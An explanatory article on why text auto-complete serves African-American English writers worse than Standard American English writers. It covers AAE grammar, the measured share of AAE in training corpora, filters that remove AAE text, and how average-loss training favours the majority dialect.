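# Unequal accuracy between dialects in text auto-complete, with African-American English as the main case

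## What are auto-complete systems, sociolects and African-American English?

Auto-complete software suggests the next word or words while a person types on a phone keyboard, in email or in a document editor. The suggestions come from a language model, a program that gives every possible next word a probability based on the words before it. The model learns those probabilities from training text, a large collection of other people's writing, so its suggestions suit people who write like most of that collection, which many writers of African-American English (AAE) do not. AAE is a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak and write. It is scarce in training text compared with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and readers expect in formal writing.

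### From typed words to suggestions

Phone keyboards show suggestions in a strip just above the keys. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017) describes how the strip works. While the user is typing a word, it shows ways to complete that word. After the user types a space, it shows guesses at the next word. Completions depend on two scores, one for how well a word matches where the user tapped and one for how probable it is according to the language model. Next-word guesses depend only on the language model, because the user hasn't yet tapped any letters of the next word.

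Each key press gives an auto-complete program new input and another chance to guess the word correctly. *Effects of Context and Recency in Scaled Word Completion* (van den Bosch, 2011) uses the example of a person typing "it feels nice". After the "i", the program tries to guess "it". After "it" and a space, it tries to guess "feels", and if that fails, it tries again after "f", after "fe" and so on.

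An auto-complete system uses the words typed so far to assign a probability to every candidate for the next word, then displays the few most probable. *N-gram Language Models*, a set of lecture notes by Minneker (2026), gives illustrative probabilities for the word after "The students opened their" of 0.35 for "books", 0.22 for "laptops", 0.15 for "minds" and 0.0001 for "refrigerator". A bar with three slots would show the first three, provided no unlisted word is more probable, and a user who wanted "refrigerator" would have to start typing it.

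The simplest way to get such numbers is to count pairs of neighbouring words, as a bigram model does. *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2024) divides the count of each pair by the count of its first word. Its example training text has three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "I" occurs three times, twice before "am" and once before "do", so after "I", "am" gets a probability of 2/3, "do" gets 1/3 and every other word gets zero. That includes "be", although "I be" can start a grammatical AAE sentence. Real systems move a little probability to pairs that never occurred in training, but a rare pair still ranks low.

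Phone keyboards long used a slightly bigger version of this idea. *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* (2022) describes a typical model as using sequences of three words, with a vocabulary of 64,000 to 128,000 words and a couple of million stored sequences. Developers usually curate the vocabulary by hand to keep misspellings out, because people use the keyboard partly as a dictionary and are annoyed when it suggests a typo. This is sensible, but it means somebody has to decide whether a spelling like "finna" is a typo.

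A counting model based on three-word sequences predicts the next word from only the previous two, whereas neural models can use a longer stretch of text, as *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021) points out. A neural model turns the words so far into a list of numbers instead of looking them up in a table of counts. It then computes a score for each word in its dictionary and rescales the scores so that they add up to one. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) describes the next-word model in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Its dictionary has 9,502 entries, and any word outside them enters the model as the same "unknown word" symbol.

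The switch has been gradual. As late as 2024, a different part of Gboard, the decoder that turns taps into words, still relied on counted sequences. *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a neural replacement. Email and document editors can run larger models on remote servers, and Google's Smart Compose suggests whole phrases in these editors. Large language models, which are neural models trained on far more text, are now coming into use for typing itself. *KeySense* (2026) describes a touchscreen keyboard on which such a model works out the intended word from a noisy string of letters, and *3-Key-Input* (2026) argues that these models undermine the old assumption that people type and correct every character by hand. Large models mostly predict fragments of words, so they can in principle spell anything, but they still rank what comes next by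 probabilities learned from other people's writing.

### Scoring the guesses

Researchers use several measures of how good the guesses are, and the measures do not always agree.

Loss is the penalty for one prediction. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the person actually wrote, measured in nats. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability nears zero. In Minneker's example, the loss would be about 1.05 nats for "books" and about 9.21 nats for "refrigerator".

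Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats. A model that always gives the correct word 0.25 has an average loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of e^1.39, which is 4. Its uncertainty is roughly that of a choice among four equally likely words. A model that gives one correct word 0.5 and the next 0.125 has the same perplexity, because its losses of 0.69 and 2.08 also average 1.39. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

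Neither measure depends on which suggestions fit on the screen. Suppose a better model raises the probability of a word from 0.001 to 0.01. The loss on that word drops a lot, from 6.9 nats to 4.6, but the writer may see the same three suggestions as before. Top-k accuracy, which is how often the wanted word is among the k suggestions shown, is closer to the writer's experience. For someone who wants "minds", the example bar is a miss at k = 1 and a hit at k = 3.

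Keystroke savings are the share of key presses that a writer avoids by accepting suggestions. Van den Bosch compares typing everything out with accepting each correct suggestion as soon as it appears, and counts accepting a suggestion as one press. For example, typing "feels" and a space takes six presses. If the correct suggestion appears after the "f", and accepting it also adds the space, the writer needs two presses and saves four of the six. The measure assumes that the writer notices every correct suggestion immediately, so it is closer to an upper limit than to what people save in practice. It also leaves out the effort of reading the suggestions, which is one reason van den Bosch tested a single suggestion at a time, while others allowed lists of five or ten.

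An auto-complete system can predict words accurately but save little typing, because next-word prediction works best on short, common words such as "of" and "the".

### Dialects, sociolects and the "standard"

Strictly, a dialect is the variety of a language spoken in a region, and a sociolect is the variety spoken by a social group, such as an ethnic group, a class or a generation. Writing on language technology mostly uses "dialect" for both, which does little harm because the two overlap. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, discuss regional and social dialects together and note that both differ from the standard variety in sentence structure, sounds and vocabulary. AAE is a social dialect with regional versions. For instance, AAE speakers in southwest Louisiana may use some patterns found in Louisiana Creole that other AAE speakers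 do not.

"Standard" describes a variety's social position, not its quality. *Black English for Lawyers*, a primer in the *California Law Review* whose author speaks the dialect, attributes the choice of a standard mostly to historical accident. It gives the example of standard German, which owes much to Martin Luther's translation of the Bible into his own variety of German. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) adds that beliefs about which variety is correct easily turn into beliefs about the people who speak the others.

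### Four features of AAE and their rules

AAE has grammatical rules, and its speakers can tell when a sentence breaks them. People who do not speak AAE often mistake it for slang or for SAE with errors.

The best-known feature of AAE is probably habitual "be". "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, or sings from time to time, not that she is singing now. *Black English for Lawyers* describes a lawyer who heard a client say "she be drunk" and thought it referred to one occasion, for which the client would have said "she drunk". The *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS, an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, shows how exact the rule is. According to the chapter, "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical because the arrangement recurs from church to church. The same sentence about a single pool is ungrammatical, because the pool doesn't move and so nothing recurs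 for "be" to describe.

"She drunk" shows the second feature, the omission of "is" or "are". AAE speakers may leave out these verbs in the present tense, as in "they running to the store", but they must keep "am", so "she tall" is grammatical and "I tall" is not. They must also keep the verb wherever SAE does not allow a contraction. An SAE speaker cannot shorten "I don't know who she is" to "I don't know who she's", and an AAE speaker likewise cannot say "I don't know who she". The omission is optional, so the same person may write "he's a teacher" in one message and "he a teacher" in the next.

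African-American English also has negative concord, which schoolteachers call the double negative. In "I don't never have no problems", the negative words agree with one another and express a single negation, much as they do in Spanish or Greek. The negative verb can also move to the front, so "Ain't nobody see nothing" means that nobody saw anything. *An Optimality Theoretic Approach to Variation in Negative Inversion in AAVE* (Sells, Rickford and Wasow, 1996) discusses "Can't nobody beat 'em", which has the word order of a question but the falling intonation and meaning of an emphatic statement. Written text leaves out the intonation, so the meaning has to be worked out from the words and their order.

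"Finna" marks the future. The *New quasi-modals* entry in eWAVE, an atlas of English varieties, glosses "I'm finna go" as "I'm about to go". The word goes where a helping verb goes, after the subject and before a plain verb, as in "we finna have a blast". In 2016, the linguistics blog Language Log traced it to "fixing to", just as "gonna" comes from "going to", but an update concluded that "fitting to" was the more likely source. It is less clear how soon the event must happen. Language Log's author thought "fixing to" more immediate than "going to", while *Black English for Lawyers* treats "finna" as nearly interchangeable with "gon'" and gives the example "he finna come up tomorrow". A dissenting judge on a US federal appeals court once called the tense of "he finna shoot me" a matter of guesswork, but "finna" clearly refers to the future.

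People also use the spellings "fitna", "fixna", "finta" and "fina". A model that works with whole words treats each spelling as a separate word, so a form already uncommon in training text becomes several even rarer ones.

### Who uses AAE, and what to call it

Not all African Americans speak AAE, and some people of other backgrounds do. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor put its speakers in the millions. *What is African American Language?*, a page from ORAAL, a University of Oregon project, explains that a closer figure is hard to give because AAE is a continuum, with many people using some of its features and not others. People of all ages speak it. Research in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on teenage boys in inner cities, which may be why the public came to think of AAE as street slang.

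Some people learn AAE as their first variety and others learn it as a second. Many speakers switch between AAE and SAE depending on the setting, using AAE with family and close friends and SAE at school, where AAE is generally not accepted. Some mix the two within one sentence. A writer's race and previous message are therefore both poor guides to the dialect of any given message.

African-American English has several names because scholars have meant different things by them. "Black English" and "Ebonics" are older labels. The linguists' definitions collected by ORAAL do not all cover the same speakers. John Rickford uses "African American Vernacular English" (AAVE) only for the casual, non-standard forms, because African Americans also use standard ones. Erik Thomas and Guy Bailey use "African American English" for any speech that listeners can recognise as African American, including middle-class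 speech, whereas APiCS uses the same name for working-class speech. ORAAL itself prefers "African American Language", partly because that name leaves open how the variety relates to English. Erica Britt and Tracey Weldon keep "English" because most speakers see themselves as speakers of English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists "White Mainstream English" and "Mainstream US English" as other names for SAE. Some of these differences are a matter of taste, but two studies of "AAE" may well have looked at different groups of writers.

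### One sentence in the suggestion bar

The sentence "She be telling people she eight," from the APiCS entry *Uses of the habitual marker*, has two of the four features. In SAE, it would be "She is always telling people she is eight."

Suppose two people type these sentences on phones whose models learned mostly from SAE. After "She", both see the suggestions "is", "was" and "said". The SAE writer taps "is", but the AAE writer wants "be" and has to type it. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.25 and "be" 0.001 (invented but plausible figures), the surprisal, or negative log probability, is 1.39 nats for the first writer's word and 6.91 for the second's. A few words later, both have typed "people she", and the phones suggest "is" again. The SAE writer wants that word, but the AAE writer's next word is "eight".

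The AAE writer could tap "is" both times. The first "is" would change the meaning, because "She is telling people" means that she is doing so now, not that she does so habitually. The second would matter little, since AAE also allows "she is eight".

Auto-complete can do worse with "finna". If the word is missing from the keyboard's dictionary and the phone has not learned it from its owner, it cannot appear in the suggestion bar, however many letters the writer types. Autocorrect may even replace it with a word that is in the dictionary. If "finna" is left in place, a model like Gboard's represents it with the unknown-word symbol, so the model cannot use the fact that a plain verb reliably follows "finna" when it predicts the next word.

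## How much African-American English is in the training text?

Training text appears to contain very little African-American English (AAE). In the open collections that researchers have checked, fewer than one document in 500 looks like AAE, and in some, fewer than one in 5,000. These counts are rough because nobody labels web pages by dialect and dialect is a matter of degree.

### Counting a dialect that nobody has labelled

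*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the self-descriptions on 10.3 million websites to study which people's pages data filters remove. The study left out race because site owners rarely state it and guessing it can introduce errors. Race would also be a poor proxy for dialect, so researchers look for AAE in the text itself.

Even AAE speakers often produce text with few signs of the dialect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) sampled 100 five-turn stretches of conversation from CORAAL, a public collection of interviews with AAE speakers. People may shift towards SAE with strangers, so the sample came only from interviews in which an African-American interviewer knew the speaker well. A linguist looked for five features, including habitual "be", omitted "is" or "are", and negative concord.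 Of the 100 stretches, 37 had none of these features, and habitual "be" occurred in only 14 of the 500 turns. A count of AAE text that required at least one of the features would miss those 37 stretches, while a looser test would also pick up text by people who don't speak AAE.

### Finding AAE through neighbourhoods

Most counts rely on a tool that Blodgett and colleagues built for their 2016 study of Twitter. They began with tweets from 2013 that carried the sender's location. For each tweet, they looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the surrounding census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 people. They averaged these percentages over all of a user's tweets. To focus on ordinary conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or many hashtags, and accounts with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million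 users.

A neighbourhood says only so much about a person, and many people switch dialects between messages, so the researchers did not label tweets by place alone. Their model has four lists of word probabilities, one for each census group, and treats every tweet as a mixture of the four. It starts from the assumption that the mixture resembles the author's neighbourhood, then repeatedly reassigns each word to one of the lists. The probability of assigning a word to list k is proportional to the word's frequency in that list multiplied by

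(n_k + 10 p_k) / (n + 10)

where n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of them currently belong to list k, and p_k is group k's share of the neighbourhood. The 10 is a setting that the researchers chose, and it gives the neighbourhood the weight of ten words. Suppose someone in an area where 20% of residents are Black writes a seven-word tweet. For the last word, this factor is 2/16, or 0.125, if none of the other six words belongs to the African-American list. If all six do, it is 8/16, or 0.5. The model can therefore recognise AAE from a writer in a mostly white area, but it needs more evidence there.

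The resulting TwitterAAE corpus includes 830,000 tweets by users who drew at least 80% of their words from the African-American list. A comparison set has 7.3 million "white-aligned" tweets.

The model had no information about the grammar or pronunciation of AAE, so Blodgett and colleagues could use both to check its results. Of 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation, 30 were more probable in the African-American list than in the others. "Sholl", for "sure", was about 1,800 times as probable there, and "iont", for "I don't", about 930 times. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have passed into general use. Among grammatical features, habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in the African-American-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones, and "gon" or "gone" for the future was about 14 times as frequent.

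The method has several weaknesses. People who attach their location to tweets may not write like everyone else. The "Asian" list mostly collected words from foreign languages, and an early version with only two lists put Spanish words in the African-American one. More seriously for AAE, the lists contain single words and no grammar. Every word in "She be telling people she eight" is one that SAE writers use every day, so the sentence gives the model little evidence of AAE, whereas one "talmbout" (talking about) is strong evidence. In a follow-up, *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) hesitated to call the two sets of tweets "AAE" and "SAE" because, strictly, the sets only correlate with where people live.

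### The share in each collection

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) applied the Twitter model to C4, a cleaned-up 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl with 365 million documents. The model labelled 97.8% of the documents white-aligned and 0.07% African-American English.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended the count to 12 open collections. It counted a document as AAE if AAE was the most probable of the model's four categories, and it sampled the four largest collections.

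| Collection | Documents | Share labelled AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| C4 before its word blocklist | 395 million | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 165 million | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
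| Olmo-mix (sample) | 3.1 billion | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

The RedPajama-v2 figure is uncertain by about 0.09 percentage points either way. All the figures count whole documents, so a long forum page with two comments in AAE will probably count as SAE.

What AAE's share ought to be is hard to determine. Black Americans are about 13% of the US population, but not all of them speak AAE, those who do also write SAE, and the English-language web is not all American. Dodge and colleagues estimated that about half of C4's pages are hosted in the United States. If Black Americans wrote 13% of those pages and used AAE in a tenth of the pages they wrote, AAE would make up about 0.7% of C4, around ten times the measured share.

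The measured share is doubtful. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE, all with a background in linguistics or language processing, to judge 1,054 of the C4 texts that the model had flagged. The speakers found AAE features in 44.7% of texts to which the model gave an AAE probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. This drop is unexpected, but many of the flagged pages were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which resemble the vocabulary of AAE tweets. The speakers confirmed about 42% of the flagged texts overall, weighted by the number of documents in each probability band.

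So more than half of the flagged documents may be false positives. The model presumably also misses AAE written in ordinary spelling, but the speakers did not read the documents it did not flag, so how much it misses is unknown.

### Language filters

Developers discard most of the text a crawler collects. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), an English-language filter alone leaves 28.2% of a raw crawl, and a standard set of cleaning rules leaves 13%. Most of the discarded text isn't AAE, but several kinds of filter remove AAE at a higher rate than SAE.

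A language identifier predicts which language a text is in, usually from short sequences of letters, so unusual spellings can cause errors. langid.py, a popular free tool, classed the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. In 2016, Blodgett and colleagues found that the tool classed 13.2% of African-American-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of white-aligned ones. They also read 300 tweets that neither langid.py nor Twitter's own identifier had classed as English, and only three were clearly in another language.

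The language of short messages is harder to identify, and the African-American-aligned tweets tended to be shorter. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore compared 20,000 tweets of similar lengths in 2017. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each tool failed to recognise as English, with African-American-aligned tweets before the slash and white-aligned after.

| Tool | Up to 5 words | 6–10 words | 11–15 words | Over 15 words |
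|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 32.0 / 29.2 | 15.4 / 8.4 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 3.8 / 0.2 |
| IBM Watson | 37.2 / 22.1 | 8.1 / 4.3 | 3.6 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 0.4 |
| Microsoft Azure | 12.4 / 5.8 | 1.5 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 |
| Twitter | 46.0 / 26.3 | 12.5 / 8.5 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 4.9 |

The African-American-aligned tweets did worse in every comparison except Twitter's on the longest messages. Length matters a lot because about 42% of the African-American-aligned tweets in the full corpus had five words or fewer.

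Blodgett and colleagues reduced the problem with a fairly simple rule. They overrode langid.py's "not English" classification whenever their own model put at least 90% of a tweet in the African-American, Hispanic and white lists combined. Among strongly African-American-aligned tweets from the following year, this raised the share recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5%.

These tools are old, and web pages are usually much longer than tweets, so the error on training text should be smaller. How much smaller depends partly on the cutoff, the score a page needs to count as English. The cutoffs that Lucy and colleagues list range from 0.5 for LLaMA to 0.99 for C4, and a page in unusual English can easily pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.99. In the 2025 audit by Deas and colleagues, language filters still gave lower scores to African-American English than to Standard American English.

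### Blocklists, "quality" and toxicity

C4's developers also removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's auto-completions. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter removed 42% of the documents that the Twitter model labelled AAE, but only 6.2% of the white-aligned ones. The list includes a reclaimed slur that is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but the filter removes pages containing it regardless of who is speaking. The list is also a crude way to find pornography, since only 31% of a sample of 100,000 removed documents fell into largely sexual clusters.

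The same list did poorly in a more recent test. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran it and three other filters on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned people's gender or origin. Their two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. The researchers deliberately favoured sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the rate for all flagged text could differ. The test also concerned mentions of groups, not dialect.

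Developers build "quality" filters by training a classifier to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia and published books, from random web pages. They then keep the pages that most resemble the reference. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, those with words like "I" or "you" scored about five percentage points lower, other things equal. The study did not test AAE, but a filter that gives conversational writing lower scores is likely to do the same to much of the writing in which people use AAE.

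Deas and colleagues compared the average scores that 16 language, quality and toxicity filters gave to strongly African-American-aligned and white-aligned pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen filters scored the African-American-aligned pages lower, which makes those pages more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference for good text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a Wikipedia standard will mainly preserve Standard American English, which is plausible, but these two filters do not fit that pattern.

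The 13-of-16 result comes from comparing pages to which the Twitter model gave a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 the native speakers had found AAE features in fewer than a third of such pages. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect lists of rappers' names. Average scores also don't measure how many pages a developer would remove, because that depends on the cutoff.

Researchers have been reporting problems with AAE for longer in toxicity classifiers, which developers use to remove abusive text. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) reports that detectors of the time associated markers of AAE with higher toxicity. The 2025 audit found the same tendency in a toxicity filter that Dolma's developers had used.

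People outside the companies cannot audit most commercial models this way. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found that developers increasingly withhold their filtering methods and data. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention any filtering of harmful text, and the share of AAE in these models' training text is unknown.

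### Scarce before filtering

Filters explain only part of the shortage. In C4, the blocklist cut the number of documents labelled AAE from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. Without it, the AAE share would still have been only 0.11%, instead of 0.07%. In RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering, the share is only 0.18%. These figures do not show how much AAE text had already been removed by language identification, but Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

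Web crawlers cannot reach much everyday AAE because it is spoken or sent in private messages. Phone keyboards do learn from what people type, but these audits do not cover that text. Most of the filters scored CORAAL's interview transcripts higher than lyrics or tweets, so many transcripts might survive filtering, but few are online. The 48 interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues used contain about 354,000 words, while C4 has 156 billion.

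### Lyrics, adverts and imitation

Some of the remaining AAE is hip-hop lyrics, which can be authentic AAE but are a poor guide to how people write to one another. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled AAE share a sequence of eight word fragments with such lyrics. Deas and colleagues think the true figure is higher, because their lyrics collection was incomplete and their search missed altered spellings.

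Other documents are imitations. Of the C4 texts in which the native speakers found AAE features, they thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by an AAE speaker. Most of these did not seem human-written. Others came from companies' social media accounts, including one that urged readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". The speakers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another on this no more than chance would predict, so the figure is unreliable.

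The mix of AAE grammatical features in C4 also differs from the mix in AAE speakers' usage. Constructions like "Ain't nobody see nothing" are common among AAE speakers but extremely rare in C4. Omission of "is" or "are" was the most frequent feature before blocklist filtering and far less prominent afterward. A model trained on C4 therefore has especially few examples of some of the grammar it would need to predict.

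If the speakers' judgements hold for all 280,604 documents labelled AAE in C4, about 42% contain AAE features, and an AAE speaker plausibly wrote about half of those. That is roughly 58,000 of C4's 365 million documents, or one in 6,300, not counting any AAE documents the Twitter model missed.

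## Why does training on average loss favour the majority dialect?

Developers usually train a language model by adjusting it until its average loss on the training text is as low as they can get it, a method statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. Every word counts equally in the average, so a dialect's influence on the model depends on how much text its writers contributed. The resulting model suits the majority dialect, even though the method contains no rule about dialects.

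### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose the training text comes from several groups of writers. Let α_k be group k's share of the text, and R_k the model's average loss on that group's words. The overall average loss is then

R = Σ α_k R_k

If the training text is 90% SAE and 10% AAE, R is 0.9 times the SAE loss plus 0.1 times the AAE loss. A change that lowers SAE loss by 0.02 nats and raises AAE loss by 0.1 nats reduces R by 0.008, so training favours it. The smaller AAE's share of the text, the larger the rise in AAE loss that a given drop in SAE loss can offset. If AAE supplies 0.2% of the text, which is near the top of the range found in audits of open collections, a drop of 0.001 nats per word in SAE loss offsets a rise of almost half a nat per word in AAE loss.

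*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls this result representation disparity. It occurs when R is low but R_max, the highest of the group losses R_k, is high because of a group with a small α_k. A developer who monitors only R will not notice the disparity. R_max is harder to measure, because online services often don't know which group a user belongs to or even what the relevant groups are. As a remedy, the paper proposes a form of worst-case training that gives extra weight to examples with high loss and needs no group labels.

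### "Is" or "be"

In an invented example, SAE writers follow certain words with "is" 95% of the time and "be" 5%, while AAE writers follow the same words with "is" 40% of the time and "be" 60%. The model's only input is those words, so it has to give every writer the same probabilities.

With shares of 90% and 10%, "is" follows in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895 of all cases. If the model gives "is" a probability q, the average loss is

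R = −0.895 ln q − 0.105 ln(1 − q)

and this is lowest when q is exactly 0.895. The best shared model simply copies the pooled frequencies, which are mostly those of SAE writers.

The loss for SAE writers is −0.95 ln 0.895 − 0.05 ln 0.105, or 0.218 nats. A model for SAE alone would have a loss of 0.199, so sharing a model raises their loss by about 0.02 nats. The loss for AAE writers is 1.397 nats, compared with 0.673 for a model of their own, so sharing raises their loss by about 0.72 nats, 37 times the increase for SAE writers.

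The difference is starker in the suggestion bar, which shows "is" to everybody if it has only one slot. That is right for 95% of SAE writers and 40% of AAE writers. A model for AAE alone would show "be", which is right for 60% of AAE writers.

The obvious remedy is to collect more AAE text. The table shows the best shared model for four different mixtures.

| AAE share | Probability of "is" | SAE loss | AAE loss | Average loss | Top suggestion | Right for SAE / AAE writers |
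|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.949 | 0.199 | 1.805 | 0.202 | is | 95% / 40% |
| 10% | 0.895 | 0.218 | 1.397 | 0.336 | is | 95% / 40% |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.430 | 0.832 | 0.631 | is | 95% / 40% |
| 90% | 0.455 | 0.778 | 0.679 | 0.689 | be | 5% / 60% |

The top row shows a fairly pure case of representation disparity. The loss for AAE writers is nine times that for SAE writers, even though the average loss of 0.202 looks excellent.

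With equal shares, the losses are much closer, but AAE writers still have nearly twice the loss and the top suggestion hasn't changed, so accuracy remains unequal. Strictly, this gap is no longer representation disparity, since neither group has a small share. "Be" becomes the top suggestion only when AAE exceeds 9/11 of the text (about 82%), and it is then wrong for 95% of SAE writers.

The model's probabilities shift gradually with the mix of dialects in the training data, but each suggestion slot shows only one word, so a small shift can change which word appears. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a similar jump in a simpler problem, where a single number has to fit two groups, one at −1 and the other at 1. If the penalty is the squared distance, the best number is the weighted average, which is −0.8 when 90% of people are at −1. If the penalty is the plain distance, the best number is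 −1 whenever that group has even a slim majority. The model's top suggestion likewise follows even a slim majority, while its probabilities change gradually, as the weighted average does.

More suggestion slots would help. With two, both groups in the example would see their word. But on a real keyboard, "be" also competes with "was", "said" and every other word, and with three slots, any word ranked fourth or lower doesn't appear.

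*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) had models fill in phrases missing from matched texts in AAE and standard English. The largest perplexity gaps were on verb phrases, so verbs are a sensible place to look for this problem.

### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

It would be a mistake to blame the shared model for the whole of the 1.397 nats. Even a perfect language model has a loss above zero, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes, because text is partly unpredictable. A group's loss therefore has two parts:

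R_k = H_k + D_k

The entropy, H_k, is the loss of a model that uses group k's true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_k, is the extra loss from using other probabilities. In the 90/10 example, H is 0.673 nats and D is 0.724 nats for AAE writers, compared with 0.199 and about 0.02 for SAE writers. The loss is therefore 1.18 nats higher for AAE writers, and about 40% of that difference would remain even if each group had a model that used its true probabilities.

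The 40% comes from the invented numbers, not from a general fact about AAE, because a 60/40 choice is harder to guess than a 95/5 one. Some AAE forms, such as "finna", make the next word easier to predict for a model that has learned them.

Whether loss is avoidable also depends on the model's input. No model can have an average loss below 0.336 nats if it is given only the words in the example. If it were also given the writer's dialect, the average could fall to 0.246 nats, and most of the improvement would go to AAE writers.

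Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, make this split more detailed by dividing the gap in error between two groups into differences in noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor. Bias, in the statistical sense, arises when a model is not flexible enough to fit both groups, and variance arises when a model depends too much on the particular examples it was trained on. The researchers recommend a more flexible model to reduce bias, more examples to reduce variance, and more information about each case to reduce noise. They tested their approach on income, hospital deaths and book reviews. Their proof covers squared errors and right-or-wrong errors, such as whether the top suggestion is right, but not log loss.

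They also prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can equalise error rates only by using extra information or making worse predictions for somebody. In the example, even the best possible model that knew each writer's dialect would be right for 95% of SAE writers and 60% of AAE writers. A developer could close this 35-point gap by making suggestions worse for SAE writers, but that would help nobody. The alternative is to find information that shows whether an AAE writer is about to describe a habit.

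With real text, nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much of the loss is avoidable. Chen and colleagues point out that noise cancels when two models are compared on the same cases. If a new model has a lower loss than the old one on the same AAE text, the difference was avoidable. A higher perplexity on AAE than on SAE is weaker evidence of avoidable loss, since the two texts may not be equally predictable. Matching the texts for meaning does not entirely solve this. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) pairs AAE tweets with SAE versions written by Google's Gemini, and a machine's paraphrase may well be easier to predict than a person's tweet in any dialect.

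### Contexts that hide the dialect

The "is/be" example assumes that the preceding text doesn't show the writer's dialect. This is often realistic, because there may be no evidence at the start of a message, and even a longer conversation between AAE speakers may contain no clear sign of the dialect.

A longer context can help by giving clues to the writer's dialect. Suppose an earlier word in the message is 12 times as common in AAE as in SAE, roughly the ratio for habitual "be" in the two sets of tweets that Blodgett and colleagues compared. If AAE makes up 10% of the text, this word raises the odds that the writer is using AAE from 1 to 9 to 12 to 9, a probability of 0.57. The best probability for "is" is then 0.57 × 0.40 + 0.43 × 0.95, or about 0.64, so "is" remains the top suggestion. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the odds to 16 to 1 and make "be" the top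 suggestion, with a probability of 0.57.

The rarer a dialect is in training text, the more clues a model needs to identify it. If AAE makes up 0.2% of the text, the odds of AAE start at 1 to 499. Three such clues raise its probability to 78%, still short of the 82% at which "be" becomes the likelier prediction. Treating a rare dialect as improbable minimises average loss, so the model is not making an error here.

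*DialectLLM* (Vicinanza et al., 2026) tested how much longer conversations help in identifying a dialect, using generated conversations in nine national varieties of English, such as Irish and Nigerian. Short conversations often fitted several varieties, while those with eight turns almost always fitted only one. But the smaller models got worse at naming the variety as conversations grew longer. They tended to guess American or British English, which is often an acceptable answer for a short conversation but seldom for a long one. Larger models did better but still showed this tendency. Qwen3-235B, one of the largest, labelled 69% of the Canadian conversations American. The study did not include AAE, and naming a variety is a different task from predicting the next word, but the results suggest that a longer context is of limited use to smaller models.

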